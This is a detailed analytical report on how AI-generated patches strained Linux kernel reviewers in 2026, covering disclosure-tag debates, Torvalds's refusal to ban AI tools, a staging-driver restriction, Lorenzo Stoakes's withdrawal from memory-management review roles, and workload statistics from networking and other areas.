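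He was probably using 1,000 as a round number. Assuming, for illustration, that each submission takes 15 minutes, 1,000 of them would take 250 hours. Split among three people, that is about 83 hours each, or roughly two working weeks.

If a reviewer can instead dismiss a submission after two minutes, the total falls to 33 hours, or 11 hours each. But some submissions will look good enough to need a full review, assumed in the table to take another four hours. Xu Xin spent a whole day reading the anon_vma series, so four hours is not an extreme figure.

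| Work on 1,000 submissions | Total hours | Hours each, three people | Hours each, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes on every submission | 250 | 83 | 125 |
| 2 minutes on every submission | 33 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 minutes each, and a full review of 20 | 113 | 38 | 57 |
| 2 minutes each, and a full review of 50 | 233 | 78 | 117 |
| 2 minutes each, and a full review of 100 | 433 | 144 | 217 |

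Quick screening saves a lot of time only if few submissions pass it. With these figures, the saving disappears once about 54 of the 1,000 submissions (5.4%) need a full review, and a plausible series that turns out to be wrong takes a reviewer as long as 120 obvious pieces of slop.

The two-minute figure also assumes that the sender accepts the decision. If one sender in ten argues and each argument takes an hour, screening 1,000 submissions takes 133 hours instead of 33. In the anon_vma thread, Stoakes rejected the series within hours and then spent days defending his decision. This explains why he cared so much about having clear permission to reject patches.

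Stoakes did not say what period the 83 hours covered, so his remark does not show how heavy the load was. Over a year, it would be less than two hours a week, but in a single month it would be about half of a full-time job, on top of his other work.

The table omits a drawback of fast screening. A reviewer who decides in two minutes will sometimes turn away a sincere beginner whose work deserved more attention, and mm was short of potential reviewers.

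### How much the label helped

Nobody in the July discussion had measured how often senders left out the Assisted-by tag. Brauner said most people outside the core group omitted it, while Stoakes said many people sending AI-generated code to mm included it. When Corbet asked documentation contributors where their work came from, they tended to admit using an LLM, apologise and add the tag from then on.

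DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, counted just over 1,200 kernel commits (changes that have entered the source) with the tag between September 2025 and 23 July 2026. The count doesn't measure what share of AI-assisted work carried the tag. It leaves out rejected patches, which would include most of the slop. It may also miss some accepted ones, since Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, wrote on 22 July that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

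Tagging patches as LLM-assisted does little to reduce the number reviewers receive, though it can shorten the conversation that follows. Stoakes agreed that the tags were poor data, but said they let him discuss an LLM's part in a patch without seeming to accuse anyone. Greg Kroah-Hartman also wanted to know when someone had used an LLM, so that he could review the patch with that in mind.

Krzysztof Kozlowski, who had objected to Sashiko's review tags in May, thought the label was worthless for this purpose. He said slop would never carry it, and that seeing it on a reasonable patch only prejudiced him against the patch. Stoakes answered, "Some information > no information." Kozlowski's claim about slop was too absolute, since Stoakes had just described a labelled series that seemed wholly generated. But the label mostly helps with honest contributors, who are also the easiest to deal with.

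Darrick Wong, a filesystem developer, judged how conscientious a sender was from all the tags on a patch and from the answers to follow-up questions. Wong gave more time to people who answered within a day or two, and little to those who sent obviously generated text without labelling it, disappeared for long periods or refused to test their patches. Stoakes replied, "I love all of this, no notes".

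Wong's method is close to the quick screening in the calculation, although Wong did not say how long it took. Part of the method depends on a disclosure rule, because a sender who leaves out an optional label has done nothing wrong.

### Torvalds refuses to restrict AI tools

On 14 July Torvalds intervened in a related argument. It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* reports that he was replying to a thread about perceived hostility to LLMs in a post from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. In the message, which Willison (2026) quoted, Torvalds wrote that he was putting his foot down as the top-level maintainer. He said Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who objected could start their own version or walk away.

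His main reason was that AI had become clearly useful. He said people might reasonably have doubted this a year earlier, but anyone who still did had obviously not used it. He wanted decisions about the kernel to be based on technical merit instead of fear of new tools. He also argued that critics of AI's mistakes should remember how many mistakes people make, and cited Sashiko, which had found bugs that human reviewers missed.

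According to It's FOSS, Torvalds acknowledged both the extra work that AI tools created for maintainers and the embarrassing bugs that the tools kept finding. He wanted developers to make sure that the tools also helped maintainers.

Torvalds's statement ruled out a general ban and did nothing to reduce the number of patches reaching reviewers. Few of the developers who had discussed a ban in 2025 thought one would work, so reviewers probably lost little when he ruled it out. He did not tell maintainers to accept any particular patch, and they could still reject one because it was wrong, it was unnecessary or its sender did not understand it. Someone listed only as a reviewer, on an R: line, still had to persuade a maintainer to reject a patch.

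Lyude Paul, a kernel developer at Red Hat, argued for firmer rules in a message that Corbet shared on social media. Paul wrote that rules on acceptable use might be the only thing that lets some employees contribute responsibly without repercussions from their employers. Such rules could prevent some bad patches without anyone having to catch slop senders, but they would work only on people who want to follow the rules.

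### A stricter rule for drivers/staging

In early August, Kroah-Hartman restricted AI in drivers/staging, the kernel's directory of unfinished hardware drivers, which he maintains and where many newcomers learn to send patches. According to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*, he said he was rejecting LLM-generated patches there after a recent "onslaught" of them.

Kroah-Hartman wanted to leave staging's many simple problems, such as untidy formatting, for beginners to fix. Existing tools could fix most of them at once, but he already refused such automated clean-ups because they would leave newcomers with nothing to practise on. An LLM that does the work for a beginner also defeats that purpose.

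He made an exception for fixes to real security bugs found with an LLM, but the submitter must test the fix on the hardware that the driver controls and explain convincingly how they did so. In his announcement, quoted in a reply to gregkh (2026), he praised LLMs for finding suspicious code but said that at least a third of their results were wrong or harmful. He did not oppose AI in general. He had used an AI-assisted testing tool to find bugs in the kernel's file-sharing code, and kept a branch for the resulting patches.

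This rule is more likely than the others to reduce what a reviewer has to read. It lets Kroah-Hartman stop reading as soon as he recognises an LLM's work, and the hardware test requires time and perhaps money from the sender. Someone who doesn't own the device can't pass that test by generating another patch. But the rule doesn't prevent people from sending patches, and some may ignore it or move to another part of the kernel.

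When someone asked gregkh what would stop people from submitting LLM-written patches until he missed one, he answered that a beginner's use of an LLM was very obvious. That may be true of simple clean-ups in code he knows well, but it was much less obvious in the anon_vma series, where developers disagreed about whether an LLM had written the code.

Mm maintainers could not easily copy the rule. Mm code runs on every machine, so a reviewer can't demand a test on rare hardware, and large parts of mm are poor places for beginners to practise. The nearest mm rule was the documentation note that Hildenbrand proposed in April, which also put the burden on inexperienced contributors. For code, mm maintainers could ask for tests that demonstrate a benefit and try to break the change. This would take less effort than arguing about authorship, but an LLM can also write tests, so someone would still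 have to read them.

### The end of required disclosure

On 2 July, the day after Brauner's message, Jeff Layton proposed removing the disclosure requirement. He said that people did not follow it consistently, that it advertised proprietary products and that nobody had explained why the kernel collected the information. Pinchart pointed out that the January guidelines still asked for disclosure, so Layton's patch would have left contributors with inconsistent instructions. Brauner thought most people in the discussion wanted the requirement gone.

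Corbet first tried the milder option, a patch of 22 July that would have shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Stoakes had approved it, but Corbet was nervous about applying it because he did not think it was his job to set such a policy. He asked the Technical Advisory Board for its opinion, and asked whether the change would persuade maintainers to stop stripping tags. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding a few words, such as "design" or "tests", to say what the LLM had done. This was close to what Stoakes and Hildenbrand wanted, and Ryabitsev had found it easy to teach an AI agent to add them.

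By October the project was changing its policy so that authors would no longer have to disclose their use of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*. Torvalds again compared LLMs to compilers and editors, and said he expected people to do their best and understand what they were doing. It is unclear whether the change also removed the January guidelines' request for disclosure.

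The change did not reduce what reached reviewers, and it probably did not increase it much, since a label would hardly have stopped someone willing to send slop. But reviewers lost an easy source of information. Stoakes had warned in July that people would take the end of the requirement as permission to do whatever they wanted. He had also said that enforcing anything becomes far harder without rules to point to.

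Reviewers could still ask an author how they had made a patch and test whether the author understood it. This takes longer than reading one line, and every answer adds another email.

### Torvalds's AI-assisted work on mm

In October, Torvalds published a branch of AI-assisted changes to the page cache, which was the best example for his own view. The page cache keeps file data in memory so that programs do not have to read it from disk again. It is part of the memory-management code, and a mistake in it could give a program the wrong data.

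The kernel stores cached data in folios, groups of one or more pages that it handles as a unit. The kernel normally adds one to a folio's count of users before reading from it and subtracts one afterwards. The count prevents the kernel from reusing the memory during the read. If many processors make small reads from the same file, they all update the same count, so they spend much of their time waiting for one another. Torvalds's branch avoids the wait by letting the kernel read without changing the count, so the code must protect the data in some other way.

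Several developers had tried to solve this problem. Torvalds had written a draft in early 2024 and had been running it on his laptop since. He now decided to finish it with an LLM. According to Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Working On A Hefty Linux Kernel Improvement With Claude Code*, he wrote that Claude Code had produced the code, the test programs and the first draft of the covering text "under my direction", and had also done some of the review. He ran the measurements on his own machine.

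One test, designed to create as much contention as possible, ran 23 times faster. Torvalds said no real workload would gain that much, and it is unclear whether he merged the branch for Linux 7.4. But a strict ban on AI-written code would have excluded a promising solution to a known problem, from someone well able to judge it. He disclosed the LLM's part and put "with-llm" in the branch name.

Other experienced developers were also submitting LLM-assisted patches. LWN.net's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* contrasted a large influx of AI-assisted patches, mostly from unknown developers, with two big mm series from established ones. Mm developers received the two series rather differently, and were evidently willing to consider LLM-assisted code when they trusted the person responsible for it.

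A strong argument for leaving the choice of tools to the author is that rules against AI would mainly restrict people who obey them, including experts who can use it well, while the worst senders would ignore them. Stoakes's requests were largely compatible with this view, because he wanted permission to reject slop and information about how people had made their patches, not a ban on AI.

Even an expert's patch needs review, however. Torvalds had more than two years' experience with his draft, but another reviewer would still have to establish that reading without the count is safe in every case. If LLMs let trusted developers write large mm changes faster, those changes will also compete for the attention of the few people who can check them, and reviewers cannot dismiss them after two minutes.

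## The withdrawal of 10 November 2026

Stoakes posted his four patches on Tuesday 10 November. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026) reports that he sent them to the main kernel mailing list and to Andrew Morton, David Hildenbrand and the people responsible for Rust in the kernel, among others. He stopped reviewing in several areas of memory management but continued to maintain most of his areas.

### Roles given up and kept

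Tom's Hardware lists five areas he was leaving: core, reclaim, Rust, THP and misc. Goodtech lists all of these except THP as reviewing roles he gave up, and says he entrusted THP to Zi Yan, one of that section's reviewers. The table compares these reports with the ten MAINTAINERS entries that named him in March 2026.

| Section | His line in March | Position after 10 November | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
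| Core | R: | Given up | None named |
| Misc | R: | Given up | None named |
| Reclaim | R: | Given up | None named |
| mm Rust | R: | Given up | None named |
| Rust alloc | R: | Uncertain | None named |
| Transparent huge pages | M: | Given up, perhaps before November | Zi Yan |
| Reverse mapping | M: | Kept | |
| Memory mapping | M: | Kept | |
| Memory mapping, locking | M: | Kept | |
| Memory mapping, madvise | M: | Kept | |

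The reports describe the patches together, so any account of how he divided the changes among them is partly guesswork. One patch each for core, misc, reclaim and Rust would make four. He could also have combined core and misc, which had started with the same reviewers, and used a separate patch for THP. Each removal probably resembled the one in June 2024, when Stoakes removed himself as a vmalloc reviewer by deleting a single R: line and gave a short explanation. He wrote then that he was leaving "for the time being", but vmalloc was still not among his entries 21 months later.

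Two Rust-related entries named him in March, one for access to mm from Rust code and the other for memory allocation for Rust code. Tom's Hardware counts the Rust role as part of memory management, which fits the first entry. Goodtech refers to Rust "components" in the plural, so he may have left both.

Stoakes's role in THP by November is less clear, because he had been a maintainer there and someone had proposed a patch in August to delete his M: line. If Morton never merged that patch, Stoakes gave up a maintainer's role in November as well as his reviewing roles. If Morton did merge it, Stoakes may have remained a THP reviewer until November, or may only have been telling people to go to Yan from then on.

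Yan knew the code well and was listed first among the reviewers when Stoakes proposed the THP section in April 2025. Goodtech does not specify whether Yan was to become a maintainer. A promotion would probably give the section three maintainers again, and Yan would be the only one who was neither leaving mm nor due to take over its main tree.

Stoakes kept all three of his memory-mapping maintainerships, along with reverse mapping, which he was redesigning. In a CV written before the May summit, he listed the same five maintainerships as the March entries and described the three memory-mapping ones as essentially the whole interface through which programs use memory management.

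Stoakes wrote in his CV that since he began working on the kernel professionally, he had become the top contributor to core memory management by patches and lines of code, and its second most active reviewer. These are his own rankings, and "core" may mean more than the section of that name. If they are roughly right, one of mm's busiest reviewers was cutting back on reviews while remaining one of its busiest authors, and his own patches would still need reviewers.

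### How much mail the change saves him

Once a reviewer's R: line is removed from the MAINTAINERS file, get_maintainer.pl stops printing their name for that area's files. The file has an "Odd Fixes" status for areas whose maintainer has little time, but nothing similar for individual reviewers. Someone who can review only occasionally must either stay listed and receive every patch for that area, or be removed.

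A patch series that touches several areas may still reach Stoakes. If it changes both core code and reverse mapping, for example, the script will name him as a maintainer of reverse mapping. He will also keep receiving replies in discussions that already include his address.

Removing the lines would not have spared him the year's most demanding dispute, over the anon_vma series in May, because that series changed reverse mapping, which he still maintains. It also would not have kept him out of the April argument over the slab documentation, because he was not listed for the slab allocator and joined by choice. It might have spared him Lian Wang's DAMON series in July, where the script named him as a THP maintainer. The withdrawal therefore probably saves him many smaller demands, mainly from the general sections.

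Other reviewers will not necessarily receive more mail. Liam Howlett and Vlastimil Babka, for example, were already listed in most of Stoakes's ten sections, so they were receiving most of these patches. But they can no longer count on Stoakes to answer a patch first. A contributor whom Stoakes would have answered may now wait longer for a reply, or get one from someone who has put off other work.

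It is not clear whether Morton had merged the four patches by early December. Stoakes could stop reviewing as soon as he sent them, but the script would keep naming him until the change reached a contributor's copy of the kernel source. Linux 7.4 had reached its second release candidate two days before he sent the patches. Changes to MAINTAINERS can go in with urgent fixes, as the one that made Stoakes a THP maintainer did in June 2025. Otherwise they would wait for the next merge window, which on the usual schedule would not open until about 20 December.

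### The reasons he gave

Stoakes first explained that, with so many AI-generated series arriving, he no longer had time for general review outside the areas he maintained. AI-generated series include more than AI slop. A sound series from an experienced developer who used an LLM also needs a reviewer, and usually a more careful reading than slop does.

He then apologised. According to *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site CNews, he said that, the way things were going, he had to reduce the load on his inbox. This helps explain why he deleted the lines instead of just reviewing less. If he had stayed on the list, the mail would have kept coming.

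Stoakes also wrote that he had at first come across slop only occasionally, then weekly, and later every few days. By November it was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more", he wrote in a passage that Tom's Hardware quotes. The passage begins with "Of course", which suggests that he gave the estimate in a reply to a colleague, not in the patches themselves.

This account gives the first three stages as frequencies and the last as a share, so they cannot be compared directly. Slop every few days might mean two or three submissions a week. That would be half of what he saw only if he saw about five submissions a week, and mm receives far more than that. Either slop rose very sharply in the last stage, or he used "what I see" to mean something narrower than all the mail he received, such as new work from people he did not know.

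If the estimate is right and the amount of other work stayed the same, slop doubled the number of submissions he saw, but not necessarily his work. Suppose he spends 15 minutes on a piece of slop and four hours on a genuine series, as assumed earlier for 1,000 submissions. With equal numbers of each, slop takes about 6% of his reviewing time. If each piece of slop is plausible enough to need the full four hours, it takes half. His estimate alone does not show which case is closer, and the calculation ignores that obvious slop can interrupt other work.

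It is also hard to decide what counts as slop. Stoakes did not explain how he arrived at his estimate of half, and experienced reviewers disagreed with him about a particular case in the dispute over the anon_vma series. He was describing his own inbox, and what reached it depended on the sections that listed him. His estimate is good evidence of how reviewing had come to feel to him, but weaker evidence of the proportion of slop in mm, and it cannot be applied to the kernel as a whole.

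The reasons reported in the press all concern the incoming patches. But Stoakes's hours for the public kernel had also been falling since the spring, which reduced the number of patches he could review. His November explanation covers the volume of patches, but it does not separate the effect of the extra patches from that of the lost hours.

### What he promised, and the replies

According to Tom's Hardware, Stoakes said he would finish the patch series he was working on and would still help occasionally. The article does not make clear whether he was writing or reviewing those series. If he was reviewing them, the promise would matter most to authors who had already revised their work in response to his comments, because a new reviewer would have to read the earlier discussion and might ask for something different.

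Stoakes can still review patches without an R: line. Anyone can comment on a patch and offer a Reviewed-by tag, and maintainers who trust him have no reason to value his opinion less because a script no longer prints his name. But he can now choose which patches to look at, and contributors have no particular reason to expect his review.

Goodtech reports that veteran mm developers, including Mike Rapoport and Hildenbrand, immediately supported Stoakes, and that several confirmed the workload was no longer sustainable. In June, Hildenbrand had offered to take over as much of Stoakes's reviewing as necessary while Stoakes worked on his redesign. Hildenbrand was also due to take over Morton's tree, so he had good reason to know how heavy the workload was and stood to take on more of it.

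The support is some evidence that others also found the work too much. But it does not establish that AI caused most of the workload, because mm already had too few reviewers for its pace of development. It is unclear whether Morton replied, or whether anyone objected to the withdrawal or to the reasons for it. Several developers had disagreed with Stoakes in the summer about labels and about his treatment of the anon_vma submitter, but they could still have sympathised with his wish for less mail.

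### Errors in the coverage

Phoronix (2026) accurately reported on the day that Stoakes was stepping away from "some reviewership roles". Other outlets made it sound more final. The CNews headline, roughly translated, begins "They've fouled the whole kernel" and says that a top Linux developer has stopped work because of the glut of AI code. The article opens by saying that the Linux community has practically lost one of its most important members, although it later explains that he will keep maintaining his own areas.

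CNews also wrote that he had given up most of his tasks and kept only a minimum. He appears to have left five or six of his ten entries in the MAINTAINERS file, which just about supports "most". But that count gives the areas he only reviewed, and was not in charge of, the same weight as those he maintained, and he kept four of his five maintainer roles.

According to the same CNews article, Stoakes divided his stream of patches among four people. This is probably a misunderstanding of the four patches. Deleting a reviewer's line does not assign the work to anyone, and Goodtech names only Yan as a successor.

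Tom's Hardware found Stoakes neither angry nor bitter, and CNews, despite its headline, reported that he had left politely and apologised. Goodtech's article, by contrast, describes him as slamming the door and calls his message a resounding outburst. His remark that the AI wave had been "horrible" is strong, but he directed it at the patches, not his colleagues.

The Tom's Hardware headline quotes a remark Stoakes made in July about the time wasted on AI slop, which makes it look like part of his announcement. The article explains the timing further down. He evidently still held that view, but the announcement was more restrained than his summer messages.

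Stoakes lists five maintainerships on his CV, and KVM is not among them. This is further evidence that Tom's Hardware and Goodtech were wrong to say he kept KVM duties. Goodtech published two days after Tom's Hardware and may have copied the detail, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation.

Stoakes said he was leaving because of the amount of reviewing. CNews reported that he did not want to work with AI-written code at all, but he did not give that as his reason. In the spring he had a low opinion of such code but favoured using AI for review.

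CNews also presented Linus Torvalds as at least partly on Stoakes's side, noting that in March he had been unpleasantly surprised by the number of patches in a Linux 7.0 release candidate. In May he had complained that AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. Both men were worried about volume, but the main problem on the security list was duplicate reports rather than poor quality. Torvalds had also opposed the explicit language about slop that Stoakes wanted in January, and had refused in July to let Linux become an anti-AI project.

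The reasons Stoakes gave in November were time, mail and the growth of slop. Goodtech connects the withdrawal with the lack of compulsory labels for AI-assisted work. About a month earlier, on 8 October, the Maintainers Summit in Prague had agreed to drop the Assisted-by tag, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), and Sasha Levin had posted a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation. Stoakes had wanted to keep some form of label, so the decision may have disappointed him, but a label would not have reduced the number of emails in any series.

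### The 25% figure

CNews reported, without giving a source, that by the end of 2026 up to 25% of pull requests to the kernel came from AI. *Из Linux вырезали и выбросили огромный кусок кода* (2026), a later November CNews story about the removal of some obsolete drivers, repeated the figure and attributed it to Stoakes. His quoted estimate was instead that slop made up about half of what he saw. The later story also blamed his departure on AI-generated bug reports, whereas he had complained about patches.

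The figure is also odd because it counts pull requests, while contributors to mm send patches by email. In kernel development, a pull request is normally a maintainer's request that Torvalds take a collection of finished changes. CNews defines the term as a request to change the kernel's code, so it may have meant ordinary patches. It also gave the figure for the end of the year, though it was writing in November.

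The closest available count is from LWN.net, which, according to LinuxStans, found the Assisted-by tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 development cycle up to its seventh release candidate. LWN thought the true share of AI-assisted changes was surely much higher. It could be 25%, in which case about two in five AI-assisted changes carried the tag. But Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the Prague summit that roughly 90% of contributors now used LLMs, which is compatible with a much larger share.

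None of these numbers can confirm CNews's figure of a quarter. LWN counted accepted changes, while CNews was describing requests, which include rejected ones. Airlie was talking about people who use LLMs at all, many of whom may write most of their code themselves. CNews offers no evidence for its figure, and nothing in Stoakes's quoted remarks supports the claim that it came from him. A quarter is not an absurd guess for the kernel as a whole, and it would not contradict Stoakes, who was speaking only of his own mail.

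## Whether the flood is easing: evidence from the rest of the kernel, November and December 2026

On 8 November, two days before Stoakes sent his patches, Torvalds announced Linux 7.4-rc2. In the message, he passed on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. He wrote that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but warned readers not to count on it.

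Torvalds said that AI fixes had driven much of the release candidate, and that he would stop mentioning this because everyone could take it for granted. He gave no numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF had more AI-written fixes than bug reports, but Starovoitov's claim, as Torvalds relayed it, was about all fixes, not only AI-written ones.

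### Fewer open bugs, more patches

Starovoitov compared fixes with reports, while Stoakes complained about patches. Both could be right, because every fix is a patch that someone has to review.

Reviewers get relief only if bug reports become rarer, because clearing a backlog gives them more patches to read. Suppose an area receives 100 bug reports a week and its developers fix 80 of them. The backlog grows by 20 bugs a week, and reviewers have at least 80 patches to read. If the developers then fix 120 bugs a week, the backlog shrinks by 20 a week, but reviewers have at least 120 patches to read. Even after the backlog is gone, keeping up with 100 new reports a week takes 100 patches, which is still more than at the start.

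BPF also had some advantages. Starovoitov wrote 40 of the changes in rc2, more than anyone else, and many of them came with a test to catch the bug if it returned. Chris Mason had been running AI reviews on BPF patches since before Sashiko existed. David Hildenbrand wrote the second most changes in rc2, with 37 to mm. So one of the reviewers mm relied on most was also writing many fixes that other people had to check.

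On 4 November OpenAI said it had scanned the kernel in October, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working attacks for 948 distinct bugs, each with a candidate patch. Developers had fixed 61 in the main kernel by the end of the scan, and OpenAI was reporting the rest in phases, so more reports were on the way. Bug reports had already overloaded the kernel's security list and, according to Phoronix's *Linux May Drop Old Network Drivers*, prompted a proposal to delete drivers for hardware from the last century.

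### The ext4 pull request

On 1 November, Torvalds suggested a way to tell whether things were improving. He said he was much happier to get AI-triggered work in the merge window than as extra fixes afterwards (quoted in Larabel, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*). He hoped this work was becoming part of normal development, but would wait to see how the release candidates looked.

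Rc2 was big, partly because Torvalds had held back a batch of scripted edits while travelling. On 22 November he called rc4 "huge". He was already used to large release candidates. In October he had described the number of changes as normal "for the new 'AI normal'", according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released*. These remarks are impressions, though, and he gave no figures to support them. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* pointed out that he had given none for 7.3-rc2 either.

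On 24 November Ted Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 filesystem, sent Torvalds a pull request for rc5. According to Linux Stans (2026), it contained 94 changes from 35 authors and added 41,197 lines. About 38,000 of the changed lines were in test files. Ts'o said the tests made it safer to check AI-generated patches, and that most of the bug fixes in the request were AI-generated.

Torvalds merged it but objected strongly. He wrote that tests and an update this large belonged on a separate branch until the next merge window, and that calling a change a fix didn't justify putting it in a release candidate. He said people and AI both keep adding bugs when they fix things. He argued that a long-hidden bug must be subtle, so its fix changes something subtle and rarely used, and may itself be wrong. He told Ts'o to "tell your AI companion to get its act together" and said he would ignore the next request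 like this one.

Ts'o replied within four hours and apologised. He had kept the tests on their own branch and put them at the end of the request so that Torvalds could easily leave them out. He offered to send a shorter request and hold the tests for the merge window. Torvalds answered that he did object, but had already done the merge and did not think it was worth undoing. He had resolved the conflicts without running the tests, and asked Ts'o to check the result.

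Torvalds cared most about the timing, but his point about subtle bugs matters more to reviewers. Excluding tests, the request changed about 3,500 lines in roughly 70 patches, an average of 50 lines each. To check one properly, a reviewer has to understand a rare case that the original author and everyone since had missed, so these short patches are harder to review than they look.

The tests may save some of that effort by catching mistakes automatically. But someone still has to check the tests themselves, because a wrong fix can pass a test that checks for the wrong thing. Torvalds merged the request within four hours, so he was evidently relying on Ts'o and the other ext4 developers to have done that checking. It is unclear how many of them had read the tests.

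Torvalds's own AI-assisted page-cache branch had a similar problem. Linux Stans, citing The New Stack, wrote that reviewers had found a race condition in it and that Torvalds had handed further work to another developer. Other people had to find the fault even though an expert was directing the LLM.

### Networking's workload

Networking provides better evidence than either release message because one of its maintainers, Jakub Kicinski, publishes statistics about its mailing list. In April 2026, Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1*, compared the latest development cycle with the one for Linux 6.18, the last release of 2025 that he considered similarly large.

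| Measure | Linux 7.1 cycle | Change from 6.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 318 | Up 21% |
| Changes merged by the core maintainers | 1,531 | Up 1.6% |
| People taking part | 874 | Up 12% |
| Authors with no earlier change in the kernel, or a first one under three months old | 168 | Up from 109 |
| Average number of versions of a patch | Not stated | Up 10% |

The maintainers merged almost the same number of changes but handled many more messages. The list had about 11 messages per merged change in the 6.18 cycle and 13 in the 7.1 cycle. Newcomers probably account for part of the increase, since Kicinski said they needed much more help.

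AI reviews were another cause. In February, Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, was fairly happy with the networking developers' own review bot, whose reviews he judged wrong or not worth reporting about 13% of the time. By April the maintainers were also getting reviews from Sashiko. It seemed to him much better at finding bugs, but most of the bugs had nothing to do with the patch under review, and it also flagged things that might not be problems. He estimated that maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews.

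In March, Kicinski (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Networking for v7.0-rc3*, suspected that AI tools were behind a set of fixes almost twice the usual size, but admitted that the data did not necessarily support this. By April he was more certain, writing that the extra work from AI tools, combined with how easily newcomers could produce plausible but incorrect code, was "pushing us beyond our limits".

He had also found a way to put pressure on companies that sent many patches but reviewed few. He now sorted submissions by how ready they seemed, based partly on each company's balance of reviews and patches. A company with a negative balance could wait up to two days longer for a review. Morton had complained in Zagreb about the same imbalance in mm, but he had no such penalty.

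The pressure continued after April. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* quoted Kicinski's report that networking had merged 632 patches as fixes and 648 as new development. He estimated that a third to a half of the development patches (roughly 216 to 324) seemed to be low-priority AI-driven fixes and clean-ups. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote. The maintainers were already using several advanced AI models to help with reviews.

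In October the networking maintainers postponed more than 50 fixes until Linux 7.4 and asked contributors to send fewer patches. That week's pull request to Torvalds was still large, according to Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel*. In late November they promoted another developer to maintainer, as NewsBreak's *Amid All The AI Generated Patches & Bug Reports, Linux Gains Another* reported. The promotion may add less reviewing time than it seems to if the new maintainer was already reviewing patches, as several of the new memory-management appointees had been.

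The networking maintainers were also struggling, but they described a somewhat different load. Stoakes estimated that about half of what he saw was slop, whereas many of the patches that wore out the networking maintainers were good enough to merge but not very important.

### Complaints outside the kernel

Software developers elsewhere had been complaining about AI slop since at least 2025. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (March 2026), Baltes, Cheong and Treude examined 1,154 posts on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. In September 2025 they searched three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "ai slop", and Hacker News for that phrase together with the word "software". They sorted the posts by theme with help from Claude Code, and one of the three then checked every label and changed 234.

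Some of the posts resembled messages on a kernel mailing list. One team with six reviewers was getting 30 sets of changes a day. Another developer said AI had shortened development, but the team now spent more time on review, so there was no apparent benefit. Baltes and colleagues compared slop to overgrazing on common land, where each person gains by taking a little more and everyone shares the damage. With slop, the sender saves time and the reviewer loses it, as Stoakes also argued in January.

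The study cannot show how common the problem is. A search for "ai slop" mostly finds people who are unhappy with AI-generated work, and the study acknowledges that it misses neutral and positive accounts. Many of the posts also concern workplaces, where a manager can tell employees to send less or review more, a power the kernel's maintainers don't have over strangers. The posts date from 2025, before AI bug reports to the kernel became much better.

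### Whether better patches help

Greg Kroah-Hartman noticed that improvement in early 2026. In The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), he said the kernel's security team used to get AI-generated reports that were obviously wrong. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said, and now the reports were real. Security teams at other open-source projects had seen the same change, and nobody seemed to know why.

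He had tried generating patches himself. He gave an AI tool what he called a really stupid prompt, and it reported 60 problems with a fix for each. He judged about two thirds of the fixes right, though they needed tidying and better descriptions. The other third were wrong but still pointed to a more or less real problem.

This was one experiment by one of the kernel's most experienced developers, who checked the results himself, so it is weak evidence of what reviewers receive from people who cannot tell good patches from bad. His August estimate for drivers/staging, that at least a third of LLM results were wrong or harmful, was no more favourable.

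A reviewer who received those 60 patches would not know which 20 were wrong, so they would have to check them all. At half an hour each, that would take 30 hours, or 45 minutes for every correct fix. If a better model got 55 right, checking would still take 30 hours, but only about 33 minutes for every correct fix. The reviewer would save some time after that first check, because correct patches need fewer new versions and cause fewer arguments. But if the better model also made it easy to send 120 patches, checking them would take 60 hours.

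Better patches are also harder to dismiss quickly. When most patches from a source are right, a reviewer may start to trust that source and miss the few that are wrong.

Kroah-Hartman said that AI reviewers often gave authors feedback before a maintainer had read the patch, and that he did not need to look at patches he saw fail the automated checks. He thought the kernel could handle the increase because it has many developers, but he still described the result as "more stuff we have to review".

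### What the available counts measure

The most complete figures are for changes that Torvalds accepted. TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) lists the number in each merge window of the year:

| Linux version | Changes in the merge window | Growth over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 12,468 | – |
| 7.1 | 13,963 | 12% |
| 7.2 | 14,395 | 3% |
| 7.3 | 16,267 | 13% |
| 7.4 | About 19,700 | 21% |

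The total rose by 58% over four releases. Torvalds thought AI was the main reason for the size of the last one, 7.4, but added that developers may have hurried to get work into it because they expected it to receive long-term support. Such a rush would explain less of the growth in earlier versions. The figures cover the whole kernel and, like the counts of tagged changes, leave out rejected patches.

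Mm does not appear to have a regular count like Kicinski's, although anyone could make one from the public linux-mm archive. Monthly patch counts would show whether the volume had grown as sharply as Stoakes believed. They would have to separate new series from new versions of old ones, since the khugepaged series alone had reached version 18 by the summer. They would not show how many patches were slop, or how many involved AI.

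The Assisted-by tag is no longer much use for judging whether the flood of AI-generated patches is easing. A tenth of changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag. If the share is lower in 7.4, the most likely explanation is that people have stopped adding it.

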